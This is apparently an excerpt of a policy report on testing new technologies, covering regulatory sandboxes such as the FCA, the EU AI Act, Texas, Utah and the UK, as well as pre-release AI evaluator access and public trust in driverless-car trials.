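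To see why, suppose the company bears only half of the damage it causes. If b is 1 and the total damage is 4, the company will want to continue as long as m is below 0.5, but the public would want it to stop once m is above 0.25. So if the company stops voluntarily, m is above 0.5 and the public would want it to stop too. The regulator should therefore leave the company free to react to bad news. A tax that rose with each step could make it stop when continuing would be better for everyone.

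The company's decision to continue is much less reassuring. It would continue with m at 0.4, even though the public would lose an average of 0.6 in each further period. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism", meaning enough confidence to satisfy the company but not the public. It is especially dangerous when the harm is a rare disaster, because each month without one makes the company a little more confident. The quota protects the public in that case. Without it, the public's possible losses have no limit in some versions of the model.

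People therefore have a sound reason to discount a company's confidence even if the company is completely honest, because it may be willing to accept more risk than the public would.

The quota doesn't have to be permanent. If the regulator is also learning, it should raise or lower the quota as its own beliefs change, and ignore the company's eagerness to expand. The exposure cap on a real-world trial can work this way if the regulator has its own source of evidence. If it depends entirely on the company's reports, its beliefs may follow the company's.

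*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning by waiting as well as by doing. The best rule then limits how much the company can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. Expanding produces some evidence faster, but other evidence takes time to appear at any scale. The Swedish breast-screening trial could have enrolled twice as many women, but the researchers would still have had to wait until the next screening to count the cancers that appeared in between. A company that expanded a hundredfold during that wait would have learned a lot about its software's reliability but nothing about those cancers.

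The rule sets a maximum speed but no minimum. A company that goes slower than the limit can still stop if bad news arrives. A harmful technology hurts the public more than the company, so the public values the option to stop at least as much as the company does, and the regulator has no reason to hurry the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, no other rule offers the same protection without giving the regulator a reason to change it later. A slower pace also gives people time to write laws and fix faults.

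These results are more cautious than many trials need. Both papers assume that a technology's spread can't be reversed, which is truer of knowledge of how to make a weapon than of a fleet of taxis, which a city can take off the road. Their results also depend on the worst case, regardless of how likely it is. A regulator with good information about what a company is learning could probably allow more testing. Neither paper gives even a rough number of cars for a city's first cap.

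### Who notices the harm, and who suffers it

Learning by doing works only if someone notices the harm. With driverless cars, an injury usually leads to a report. But many American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool without measuring whether it worked, so they learned very little from using it.

In Gans's model, with m at 0.3, full use is worth 0.43 if it is certain to reveal a harm, but only 0.025 if it has a 50% chance of doing so, because the regulator will then often keep a harmful technology in the second period. If the chance is below about 47%, the regulator would do better to refuse. A rule that requires companies to measure and report outcomes can raise that chance enough to make full use worth allowing, without making the technology itself any safer.

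Stopping the use of a technology also doesn't necessarily undo its harm. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Elaine Herzberg's death, so the testing was reversible in Gans's sense, but her death was permanent. Gans counts such losses in the first period and weighs them against the benefits.

Stopping can be difficult for practical reasons too. A hospital can easily switch off its software, but if its doctors are out of practice working without it, patients may be worse off than before the trial. A regulator can make a trial easier to reverse by setting an end date and keeping the old service running alongside the new one.

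The models add everyone's gains and losses together, so a trial can count as worthwhile even if the company and its passengers gain while pedestrians get hurt. Someone crossing the street didn't agree to the trial and may never ride in the car. Compensation and choosing places where the people at risk also stand to benefit would help, but people would still be exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

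Cities can also benefit from the risks other cities take. If m is 0.3, a city that allows full use immediately expects a total of 0.43. A similar city that waits and copies a successful result avoids the first period's expected loss, so it expects 0.63. Each city would rather go second, but if they all wait, they all get nothing. Gans points out that places that can learn from each other therefore tend to do too little testing. Evidence could be lacking even if everyone trusted the company. A national government could fix this by paying the first city, as long as the results would apply elsewhere.

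### What public distrust would change

None of these models includes public distrust. The simplest way to add it is to assume that officials act on the public's estimate of the risk. Suppose experts put m at 0.3 and voters put it at 0.5. The trial is worth allowing at 0.3, but at 0.5 its expected total is −0.55, so officials who follow the voters will refuse it. If people can learn only by doing, the problem becomes circular, because the refusal prevents the evidence that could change the voters' estimate. But the model doesn't determine which estimate is right, and if the voters are right, the refusal protects them.

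Distrust could also make a trial less valuable by ending it too soon. Suppose bad luck causes an incident in 40% of trials of harmless systems, as in the example of the ten pilots, and public anger then stops the technology for good. With m at 0.3, the expected total falls from 0.43 to 0.18, and the highest acceptable probability of harm falls from 0.39 to 0.34. A regulator that expects this reaction has reason to refuse some trials that would otherwise be worthwhile. The regulator could recover part of the lost value by agreeing with the public in advance on which incidents will end a trial and which will only pause it, and on what the company must show before a paused trial resumes.

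People may also refuse to believe a good result. The regulator would then have to keep the technology out in the second period whatever the trial found, so the trial would have to be worth running for its first-period effects alone. With these numbers, that requires m to be below 0.25, the same threshold as if the regulator had learned nothing from the trial.

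## Regulatory sandboxes as a source of evidence

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator and a company can agree before a trial begins on how large it may grow and what will stop it. Officials who doubt a system can therefore allow a small trial and observe the results, so sandboxes seem well suited to cases where distrust prevents the testing that could build trust. But governments have mostly created sandboxes to help new companies reach the market, and a sandbox can do that well without showing whether a product is safe.

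### From application to final report

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies, opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, and dozens of countries copied it. To enter, a company had to show that its product was new, that consumers might benefit, and that it needed the FCA's help to test the product. In the first two rounds, 146 companies applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those ran tests.

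The company and the FCA agreed on a plan that limited the number of customers and usually ended the test after about six months. Many companies had no license to offer financial services, so the FCA gave them a restricted one that covered only the test. The FCA could also waive one of its own rules, though not an Act of Parliament, explain how a confusing rule applied, or promise not to punish a company that kept to the plan.

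An officer from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) monitored each test, and the safeguards depended on the product. Companies that sent money using digital currencies had to refund customers if the money went missing. For automated financial advice, qualified advisers checked what the software recommended. Their checks protected customers but, like a human monitor in a driverless car, hid how the software would perform alone. Every company also needed a plan for closing its test early without leaving customers stranded.

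When the test ended, the company gave the FCA a final report, and the FCA could use what it had learned to change its general rules. Evidence is most often lost at this point. In October 2017 the FCA reported that about 90% of the companies that had finished testing in the first round were moving toward a wider launch, but it didn't publish the companies' own reports. If a product failed, the FCA's staff may have learned a lot from it, but a rival planning the same product couldn't read the report.

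Some of the smaller companies struggled to find enough customers for their tests, and a company could complete its test without comparing its customers with anyone else's. Publishing the reports would not have supplied the missing data.

### What studies of the FCA's sandbox measured

In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, the most careful study of the scheme, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to companies that did not enter, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. Companies that entered were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

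The main difficulty for a study like this is that the FCA chose which companies entered the sandbox. Suppose 100 companies apply, half of them strong and half weak, and that 80% of strong companies survive compared with 40% of weak ones. If the regulator accepts 30 strong companies and 10 weak ones, 70% of the accepted companies will survive, compared with 53% of the rejected ones, even if the sandbox has no effect. Cornelli and coauthors partly addressed this problem by comparing early entrants with companies that the FCA accepted in later rounds, so the effect on funding is probably real.

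However, funding is an effect on companies. A lender can attract investors by overcharging borrowers, which would look like a success in a study of funding. A researcher who wanted to know whether consumers were safer would need to compare complaints and losses among customers of sandbox companies with those among customers of similar companies outside the sandbox. A researcher who wanted to know whether the regulator learned anything would look for decisions that changed because of a test, including decisions to refuse a product.

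An American regulator came closer to measuring what happened to customers. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised not to take certain actions against Upstart, which used machine learning to decide who got a loan. In return, Upstart had to compare its model's decisions with those of a more conventional model. The bureau published the results in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average cost of its approved loans was 16% lower.

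The results came from Upstart, and they don't show whether the extra borrowers were better off with a loan. But they are far more useful than a figure for capital raised, because the bureau and the company had agreed on a comparison that the model could have failed. The arrangement ended in 2022 at Upstart's request, after the company found that waiting for the bureau to review model changes slowed it down. A sandbox for AI faces this problem constantly, since the company will usually want to improve the system before the regulator has finished measuring it.

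### Two ways to test under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act lets companies test a system with real people before selling it, either in a sandbox (Articles 57 to 59) or outside one (Articles 60 and 61).

In a sandbox, the company agrees on a plan with a national authority, which advises it and supervises the work. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, though the company must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop a test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. Article 59 also lets companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves the public interest in a field such as health or transport. The Royal Free hospitals got into trouble for a similar use of data when they let DeepMind test an app on patients' records. Article 59 provides a legal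 basis and requires a short public summary of the project, but patients might still object.

When a test ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what everyone learned. The company can show this report to the bodies that decide whether its product meets the Act's requirements, which must take it into account favorably. The public can read it only if both the company and the authority agree. A company whose product did badly has a reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably make sandboxes look more successful than they were. The authorities must also publish yearly reports, or at least summaries of them, and a yearly report that covered every test could reveal the failures.

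Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit. A company sends a test plan to the national authority, and in many countries it may go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Someone must be able to ignore or reverse the system's decisions, so a company testing software that ranks job applicants would need a way to reconsider applicants the software ranked low.

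Participants normally have to give informed consent. The company must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how to have a decision reversed. Law enforcement tests don't require consent when asking for it would make the test impossible. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data.

The right to withdraw is fair to participants, but it can distort the results. Suppose a system treats 10 of 100 people badly, and 5 of those 10 withdraw and have their data deleted. The company would then find 5 bad outcomes among 95 people, or about 5%, when the true figure was 10%. It could avoid most of this error by keeping an anonymous count of outcomes and reporting how many people withdrew.

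Companies also have to register each test in an EU database, but only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to publish it. A job applicant who takes part in a test will receive its registration number, but a journalist who looks up that number may find nothing.

### Later deadlines and early sandboxes

The 2024 Act gave every member state until August 2, 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the final version extended the deadline to August 2, 2027. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

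The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products as safety components. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before the first of these rules applies, less time than one ordinary real-world test takes. Until the high-risk rules apply, the promise not to fine companies for breaking them is worth little to those companies.

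Some countries started early. France's data protection authority has run sandboxes since 2021, and Denmark opened one for AI in 2024, mainly to advise organizations on privacy law. Spain set up a trial version of the Act's sandbox under a 2023 decree and picked 12 high-risk systems for it in 2025. Its most visible product was a set of guides to complying with the Act. Like the reports from Britain's AI Airlock, the guides help regulators and companies understand the rules, but they don't measure how often a system makes mistakes or whether it hurts anyone.

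The amendments allow the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, to open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. Europe's data protection bodies had asked for national privacy authorities to be directly involved in supervising it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The amended law also allows for real-world tests of AI in a group of products that includes cars, trains and aircraft. Consent will be much harder to arrange for these tests than for tests on job applicants, because a company can't ask everyone who might cross the street to sign a form.

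### Texas, Utah and a British proposal

Britain's government is considering a much broader sandbox. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes an economy-wide scheme that would oversee AI products "that current regulation hinders". The government would change selected rules for participating companies. According to the law firm Wiggin, it intends to keep some protections from being changed, including those for consumers, workers, safety, fundamental rights and intellectual property. Either the government would run one central lab, or regulators would each run their own.

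The call for evidence closed in January 2026. In a written answer that June, a minister still described what the lab "would" do and said the responses would inform further work on the policy (UK Parliament, 2026).

Texas has a law but has been slow to put it into practice. Since January 1, 2026, its Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has provided for a program in which a person can test an AI system "for a limited time and on a limited basis" without the usual state license or registration. The limit is generous. Tests can last up to 36 months, six times as long as a typical test at the FCA, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Companies have to send the state quarterly reports on performance, risks and benefits. The Department of Information Resources runs the program in consultation with a new state AI council, but GovTech, a publication about government technology,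 reported in 2026 that appointments to the council were still pending. (Texas has another sandbox for public bodies and their suppliers, described in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2026).)

Utah's scheme is the one with real users. Its AI policy office signs an agreement with each company. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the agreement must set the number and types of users, any geographic limits and the safeguards. The company must still obey every law the agreement doesn't waive or modify, and the office can remove it from the scheme at any time for any reason. The office has signed agreements with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, Dentacor for help in diagnosing dental conditions, and Doctronic for the prescription pilot, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

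| | UK AI Growth Lab | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Undecided, but aimed at companies whose AI products existing rules obstruct | Anyone whose application the state approves | Companies that use or want to use AI in the state and meet the office's criteria |
| What the regulator can relax | Selected rules, outside a list of protected areas | Licensing, registration and other state rules, but not the state's bans on certain harmful uses of AI | Whatever the agreement specifies, including exemptions and lower fines |
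| What the public learns | Undecided | A yearly report to the legislature on overall results | The office's findings and recommendations for legislation |
| Status in late 2026 | Proposal | In law, with council appointments reported as pending | Operating |

None of the three guarantees that anyone outside government will see the results of a particular test. Texas requires its department to keep companies' trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and a yearly report on overall results could hide a single test that went very badly.

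A sandbox can also lead to new rules without evidence from a trial. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, when ElizaChat's agreement was less than a year old. The policy office had chosen mental health as its first subject and had talked to companies, clinicians and others about it. The law is based more on those conversations than on measurements of how teenagers fared with the app, though it may still be a good law.

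In 2026 the state added a milder tool, the "joint interpretation agreement", which the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* defines as one that clarifies how a state law or rule applies to AI. If a company is holding back only because it doesn't know whether a law covers its product, such an agreement could allow a trial without weakening anyone's protection.

Relaxing the rules will produce more trials only if the rules are preventing them. The Royal Statistical Society's AI task force welcomed the British plan but argued in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* that the biggest barriers to using AI are a lack of skills, data that isn't ready, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. By contrast, the industry group techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* presents the lab as a safe way to test products in heavily regulated fields. Both could be right about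 different organizations, since a startup whose software renews prescriptions couldn't operate without a waiver, but a waiver won't help a hospital with disorganized records.

### What critics say, and how defenders answer

Knight and Mitchell warned in *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020) that a sandbox gives the companies inside it an advantage over their competitors. A company that gets in may avoid a costly rule, attract investors and meet regularly with its regulator, while its rivals have to obey the rule and wait for answers by email. Defenders reply that anyone can apply, and that small companies benefit most because large ones already have lawyers and contacts. This is a fair answer to the complaint about who gets in, but it doesn't help the rivals outside. The advantage should at least be short, and 36 months is a long time for it to last. When the test ends, the regulator should either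 change the rule for everyone or apply it to everyone.

Companies in a sandbox also differ from those outside it. They volunteered, and the regulator picked those that seemed most promising and best prepared. If their tests go well and the regulator relaxes the rule for everyone, less careful companies will benefit too, and the tests provide little evidence about how those companies will behave. Regulators could reduce this problem by inviting a few companies that hadn't applied, or by relaxing the rule in stages and watching the newcomers closely.

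Defenders of sandboxes argue that companies are more open with a regulator that isn't trying to catch them out. One company working with Utah's office told TechBuzz News (2024) that the more it told and showed the state, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy". This openness is useful because regulators otherwise depend on what companies are required to disclose. But a critic could cite the same statement as evidence that sandboxes give participating companies unfair influence over policy, since patients, customers and competitors also have views on it but don't get the same regular access to the regulator.

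A third complaint is that a sandbox weakens people's protection when a product is least proven. The EU and Utah schemes both keep most of the law in force, and the EU's leaves companies liable for the harm they cause. But a right to compensation is worth little against a startup with no money, so a regulator that waives a safeguard should require insurance. It should also make sure that customers know they are part of a test, because people in Meyer and colleagues' experiments often objected that nobody had asked or told those affected.

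Brown and Piroska, in a 2022 article on financial sandboxes, used the word "riskwashing" for the way a regulator's involvement can make a risky product look safe. Companies raise more money after entering the FCA's sandbox, as one would expect if investors treat admission as a seal of approval. Defenders can reply that the FCA does examine the companies, so investors are right to treat admission as good news. The funding figures are compatible with both views. Researchers could distinguish between them by checking whether customers of sandbox companies end up with fewer complaints and losses, but few sandboxes publish that data.

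### How to get usable evidence from a sandbox

A company might want to test software that advises people on their debts in a sandbox with 200 customers. The regulator would want to know whether the software gives unsuitable advice less often than human advisers do.

They should write that question down before the test starts, along with what counts as unsuitable and what result would lead the regulator to refuse a license. Otherwise the company can look through its data at the end and report only what went well, such as how quickly customers got an answer or how much they liked the app.

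The regulator also needs to know how often human advisers give unsuitable advice to similar customers. Without that figure, it can't tell whether a 5% rate for the software would be good. The fairest method is to assign customers at random to the software or a human adviser, and have experts judge the advice without knowing its source. If random assignment isn't practical, the software could record the advice it would have given while a human adviser deals with the customer.

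The test also needs enough customers. Suppose human advisers give unsuitable advice to 10% of their customers and the software to 5%. With 200 customers in each group, the test would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 435 in each group. A regulator that sets the exposure cap only by how many people it is willing to put at risk may approve a test that exposes 200 people to the software but is too small to reliably show that the software is better. If 435 is too many to put at risk at once, the company could start with 50 and expand as long as no serious mistakes turn up.

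Failed tests have to be published as well. If 20 companies test products that are no better than what people already use, and each product has a 5% chance of looking better through luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only the successful companies publish, the public will read about one promising product and never hear of the other 19. Regulators could prevent this by listing every test publicly before it begins and publishing its main result by a fixed date, with trade secrets removed. The EU's database already has an entry for each test outside a sandbox, so making those entries public would be an easy first step.

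Finally, the results have to inform the general rules. BILETA (2026), an association of law and technology scholars, urged the British government to convert evidence from its lab into "streamlined, dynamic secondary legislation", which ministers can make faster than an Act of Parliament. Speed would help companies waiting outside the sandbox, but it would be a mistake if the evidence consisted of three volunteers' final reports. The government could guard against that by allowing the faster process only for tests with a comparison group and published results.

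### Testing AI models before release

Outside evaluators can work inside an AI company to look for dangers in a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, before the public uses it, so distrust of a public trial is less of an obstacle. But the company may limit what the evaluators publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

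OpenAI has also loosened its control. In June 2026 its communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about one of its models. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of them, the research nonprofit Transluce. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI without accepting payment from the company. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and didn't get. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), another group, Apollo Research, can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Safety researchers complained to NPR that the program fell far short of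 what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The most worrying restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but if a model were too dangerous to release, Transluce couldn't publish the results explaining why.

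## Whether trials build trust, and on what terms

A trial can produce good evidence without increasing people's trust in the system, leaving distrust as an obstacle to further testing. Researchers have studied whether trials build trust mostly with driverless cars and slow shuttles, by asking people how they felt before and after a ride. Passengers tend to feel more positive afterward, but nearly all of them volunteered. There is much less research on pedestrians and drivers who did not choose to share a street with the vehicle.

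### Why riders' higher trust proves little

Americans who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than those who haven't. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Of those who had taken a ride, 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. A Pew survey found a similar gap, with 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders saying they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

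A gap like that could appear even if riding never changed anyone's mind. Batur and Pendyala's survey implies that, of every 1,000 Americans, about 70 had ridden in a driverless car and about 247 were comfortable riding alone, including 50 of the riders. If all 50 were already comfortable before their first ride, then 20% of comfortable people had tried a driverless car, compared with just under 3% of everyone else, and that difference alone would produce the whole gap. Such a difference is plausible, since people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education.

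A London trial shows how large the head start can be. Project Endeavour, funded by the British government, gave members of the public rides in Greenwich in August 2021. According to Houghton's *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?*, the share of participants who believed the cars were safe rose from 68.3% before the ride to 83.6% after it. In a national survey run alongside the trial, only 29.9% thought self-driving vehicles would be safer than ordinary ones. The passengers were therefore 38 points more confident than the public before the ride, and their confidence rose another 15 points after it. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have been asked different questions, although according to CiTTi Magazine's *Trust in autonomous vehicles grew following Project Endeavour, study finds*, the passengers also compared the cars with human-driven ones.

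Only a little over a hundred passengers took part, and they had registered online for a slot, according to the project report by DG Cities, the company that studied their attitudes. Two trained staff rode in each car and answered questions, so some of the 15 points may reflect a pleasant conversation with them.

### What changes after a ride

Asking the same people before and after a ride at least accounts for the trust they already had. Li, Shi and Li (2024) did this in *Effect of riding experience on changing opinions* with 159 people, most of them attending a 2019 conference on automated vehicles in Florida. The route was about 200 meters long and included a portable traffic light, and a person sat in the driver's seat throughout. Afterward, 51 rated the technology safer than they had before, 28 rated it less safe, and 80 hadn't changed their minds.

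Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time, so something probably shifted opinion. It may not have been the ride, because there was no comparison group that spent the same hour listening to talks about automated vehicles without taking the ride. More than one person in six was more worried after a successful ride.

A more recent study, *Veterans' Perceptions of Shared Autonomous Electric Shuttles* (2025), made more effort to reach people who weren't already enthusiasts. It recruited 77 military veterans in four Florida cities and paid them to take part. They rode for about 25 minutes in most places, in shuttles that go no faster than 10 miles per hour. Their overall acceptance rose, though rural veterans improved only on a measure of perceived barriers. The veterans who were least accepting at the start changed most. This may not mean that rides convert skeptics,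 because people who give unusually low answers to a survey tend to give more typical ones the next time, even without a ride.

The biggest increase comes from some of the weakest data. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Survey Data from Automated Shuttle Pilot in North Carolina* (2026) reports that during a 13-week pilot in Cary, the share of respondents who strongly agreed that automated vehicles were safe rose from 14.2% before riding to 34.8% after. The shuttle carried 1,718 passengers, but the survey, offered through links and QR codes, got only 204 usable responses, and people who found the ride dull or alarming had little reason to respond.

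Rides can also lower trust. Long, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Before and after riding*, interviewed 161 people before and after a shuttle ride on open roads in Dunedin, Florida, and recorded how the shuttle behaved. An unsatisfactory ride worsened people's attitudes. Their views of riding in a shuttle held up better than their views of meeting one as a pedestrian or another driver. Sudden braking bothered them most when they thought of themselves as drivers, which makes sense because a passenger who lurches forward can easily imagine being in the car behind. A trial may therefore win people over as passengers while making them more wary on behalf of other road users.

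Hardly any of these studies followed people for long. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* hints at what longer studies might have found. It tracked 22 people over five drives with a system that did only part of the driving. Their trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and slipped a little before the next one, but it was still higher before the fourth drive than before the first, so the gains accumulated. Trust fell during the fifth drive, when the system failed. *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point*, a commentary from the Singapore university SUTD, proposes the tougher test of whether people keep using a service once the novelty and the free tickets have gone. That would measure passengers' trust well, but it would leave out people who never wanted to board.

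### What happens when the cars come to town

Comparing cities brings in people who haven't ridden driverless shuttles. Jiang, Zheng and Mondschein surveyed 1,800 people in April 2020 for *Acceptance of driverless shuttles in pilot and non-pilot cities*. Half lived within 6 kilometers of a driverless pilot in Phoenix, Boston, Arlington or New York, and the other half lived in four similar cities without one. People near the pilots were more positive about the shuttles and expected to use them more often.

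Nobody had surveyed either group before the pilots, and the two samples differed in other ways. Men made up 55% of respondents in the pilot cities but only 40% elsewhere. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (daily), men's expected use averaged 3.61 in the pilot cities and 3.21 elsewhere, while women's was nearly the same (2.71 and 2.72). If each sample had been half men, the overall gap would have shrunk from 0.29 to about 0.20. The remaining gap could still reflect where companies choose to run pilots. The same problem affects figures from the market research company JD Power (2024), which found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of non-riders overall.

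San Francisco has the most encouraging record over time. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports that support for driverless cars there rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favors the cars, so its polls warrant some caution, but a change this large is hard to attribute to question wording. Americans as a whole became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the cause of San Francisco's shift was local.

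GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) lists familiarity first among the possible reasons for the improvement between the two polls. When its pollsters asked 539 supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers. In another survey, *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), more than 76% of respondents said seeing more people use autonomous taxis increased their own trust, though people are often wrong about why they trust things. Cruise also left San Francisco's streets between the two polls. Some residents may have disliked Cruise rather than driverless cars, in which case part of the improvement came from a regulator removing the company.

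### What a crash does

AAA asked American drivers about self-driving cars in late 2017 and again in April 2018, a few weeks after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The share who would be too afraid to ride rose from 63% to 73%, and was still 71% in early 2019. A Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system had also died in March 2018, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of Uber's crash.

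The lasting rise in distrust of eight to ten points was about half as large as the improvement among Endeavour's passengers, but it occurred across the whole country rather than among a hundred volunteers. One failed trial can therefore undo far more trust than many successful ones create, at least while few people have ridden in a self-driving car. In San Francisco, support grew after Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, which suggests that the damage isn't always permanent.

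### Telling people about safety

One British survey result seems to show that information builds support for autonomous vehicles better than any ride. The law firm DWF's *Is public confidence slowing the development of self-driving cars?* (2025) reports that support rose from under 50% to nearly 75% in a DG Cities survey "when respondents were told" that the vehicles could reduce serious injuries and deaths.

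According to Traffic Technology Today, the DG Cities survey asked people whether they would support widespread adoption of the cars on the condition that it cut the number or severity of serious injuries and deaths by 5%. The respondents hadn't learned anything about how safe the cars were, and they could agree without believing that the cars would meet that condition.

The research is still useful as a measure of what people want. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes another DG Cities survey, of 1,000 people. In that survey, 36.8% said they would use a vehicle that was as safe as a careful and competent driver, 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters would use one that was much safer.

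However, nobody could show in a trial that a fleet met the 5% condition. In 2023, 29,711 people died or suffered serious injuries on British roads, where vehicles travel about 330 billion miles a year. By Kalra and Paddock's method for deaths, a fleet would need to drive roughly 26 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 5% improvement. That is almost a hundred times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by mid-2026. A company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers would therefore have to ask the public to trust its safety claim without proof from a trial.

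*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes an experiment, with only 70 participants, that gave people reassuring information about an automated vehicle's risks, alarming information, or none. The reassured group trusted the vehicle more than the uninformed group did, and the alarmed group trusted it less. But when the vehicle made errors, perceived risk rose more in the uninformed group than in the alarmed group. A city that admits in advance that its test cars will probably crash may therefore lose some trust at the start but keep more of it after a crash.

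Longer conversations can shift opinion too. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk attended workshops where they questioned experts and discussed driving scenarios. The workshops included no rides, but the share of participants who thought that Britain's legal standard, a "careful and competent" human driver, was reasonable for automated vehicles rose from 38% to 73%. However, the question measured support for the standard, which is easier to gain than belief that a car meets it.

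None of this shows whether a ride changes minds more than information does. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a ride, a set of safety figures, both or neither, and survey them again months later. *When Innovation Meets Resistance*, an experiment that researchers at Wuhan and Peking universities have registered, covers only the information half of this. They plan to vary what people read about autonomous taxis, emphasizing either efficiency or job losses, and then track how often those people use the taxis.

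### The people who never agreed to take part

People who don't trust a driverless test car can refuse to ride in it, but it may still hit them on the sidewalk. In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) point out that road tests meet the definition of research in the Common Rule, the US regulations that protect people in federally funded studies. Most driverless-car testing has no federal funding, so the rule doesn't apply. If it did apply, a company could get informed consent from its passengers, but not practically from everyone who might cross the street.

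One proposed way around this problem borrows from emergency medicine. An unconscious patient can't consent to a trial of a new treatment, so American rules let a review board approve some of these trials if the researchers consult the community first and publish the results afterward. Similarly, under this proposal, a city could consent for its residents, provided the company gives it enough data to know what it is agreeing to.

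The analogy is limited because the emergency rules cover patients whose lives are already in danger and who might benefit from the treatment themselves, while a pedestrian was in no such danger before the car arrived. When a city consents for its residents, a majority also accepts a risk on behalf of people who may have voted against it.

Learner drivers practice on public roads without asking pedestrians for permission. People accept this because an instructor is in the car, someone has insurance, and almost everyone benefits from a system in which people can learn to drive. Testing a fleet of self-driving cars with human monitors is similar in many ways, but a company owns the results, and a mistake in its software is present in every car at once.

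### Sixteen conditions, applied to New York

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, treats new technologies as experiments on society and lists sixteen conditions for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable. The first seven are about avoiding harm, the next two about doing good, the next four about people's autonomy, and the last three about justice. The table applies them to Waymo's trial in New York City, which ended in March 2026.

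| Condition | Waymo's New York trial |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Partly met: other cities had records, but their traffic may be different |
| Someone monitors the data and risks while protecting privacy | Mostly met: Waymo sent officials ten reports, though its cameras also filmed passers-by |
| The experimenters are able and willing to adapt or stop | Met: testing stopped when the permits expired |
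| They contain the risks as far as is reasonable | Met: eight cars, each with a human monitor |
| They scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | Partly met: the trial started small but never reached a second stage |
| The setup is flexible and avoids locking the technology in | Met: nobody had come to depend on eight cars |
| The experiment doesn't weaken society's resilience | Met: taxis and subways ran as usual |
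| It is reasonable to expect social benefits | Met, if Waymo's safety record elsewhere carries over |
| Responsibilities are clear | Mostly met: the state, the city and Waymo each had a defined role |
| The people exposed know about it | Weakly met: some had read the news or recognized the cars |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | Met: state and city agencies issued the permits |
| The people exposed can influence it | Weakly met: they could vote, and organized groups could lobby |
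| The people exposed can withdraw | Not met, short of avoiding the streets involved |
| Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit especially | Doubtful: children and slow walkers used the same crossings |
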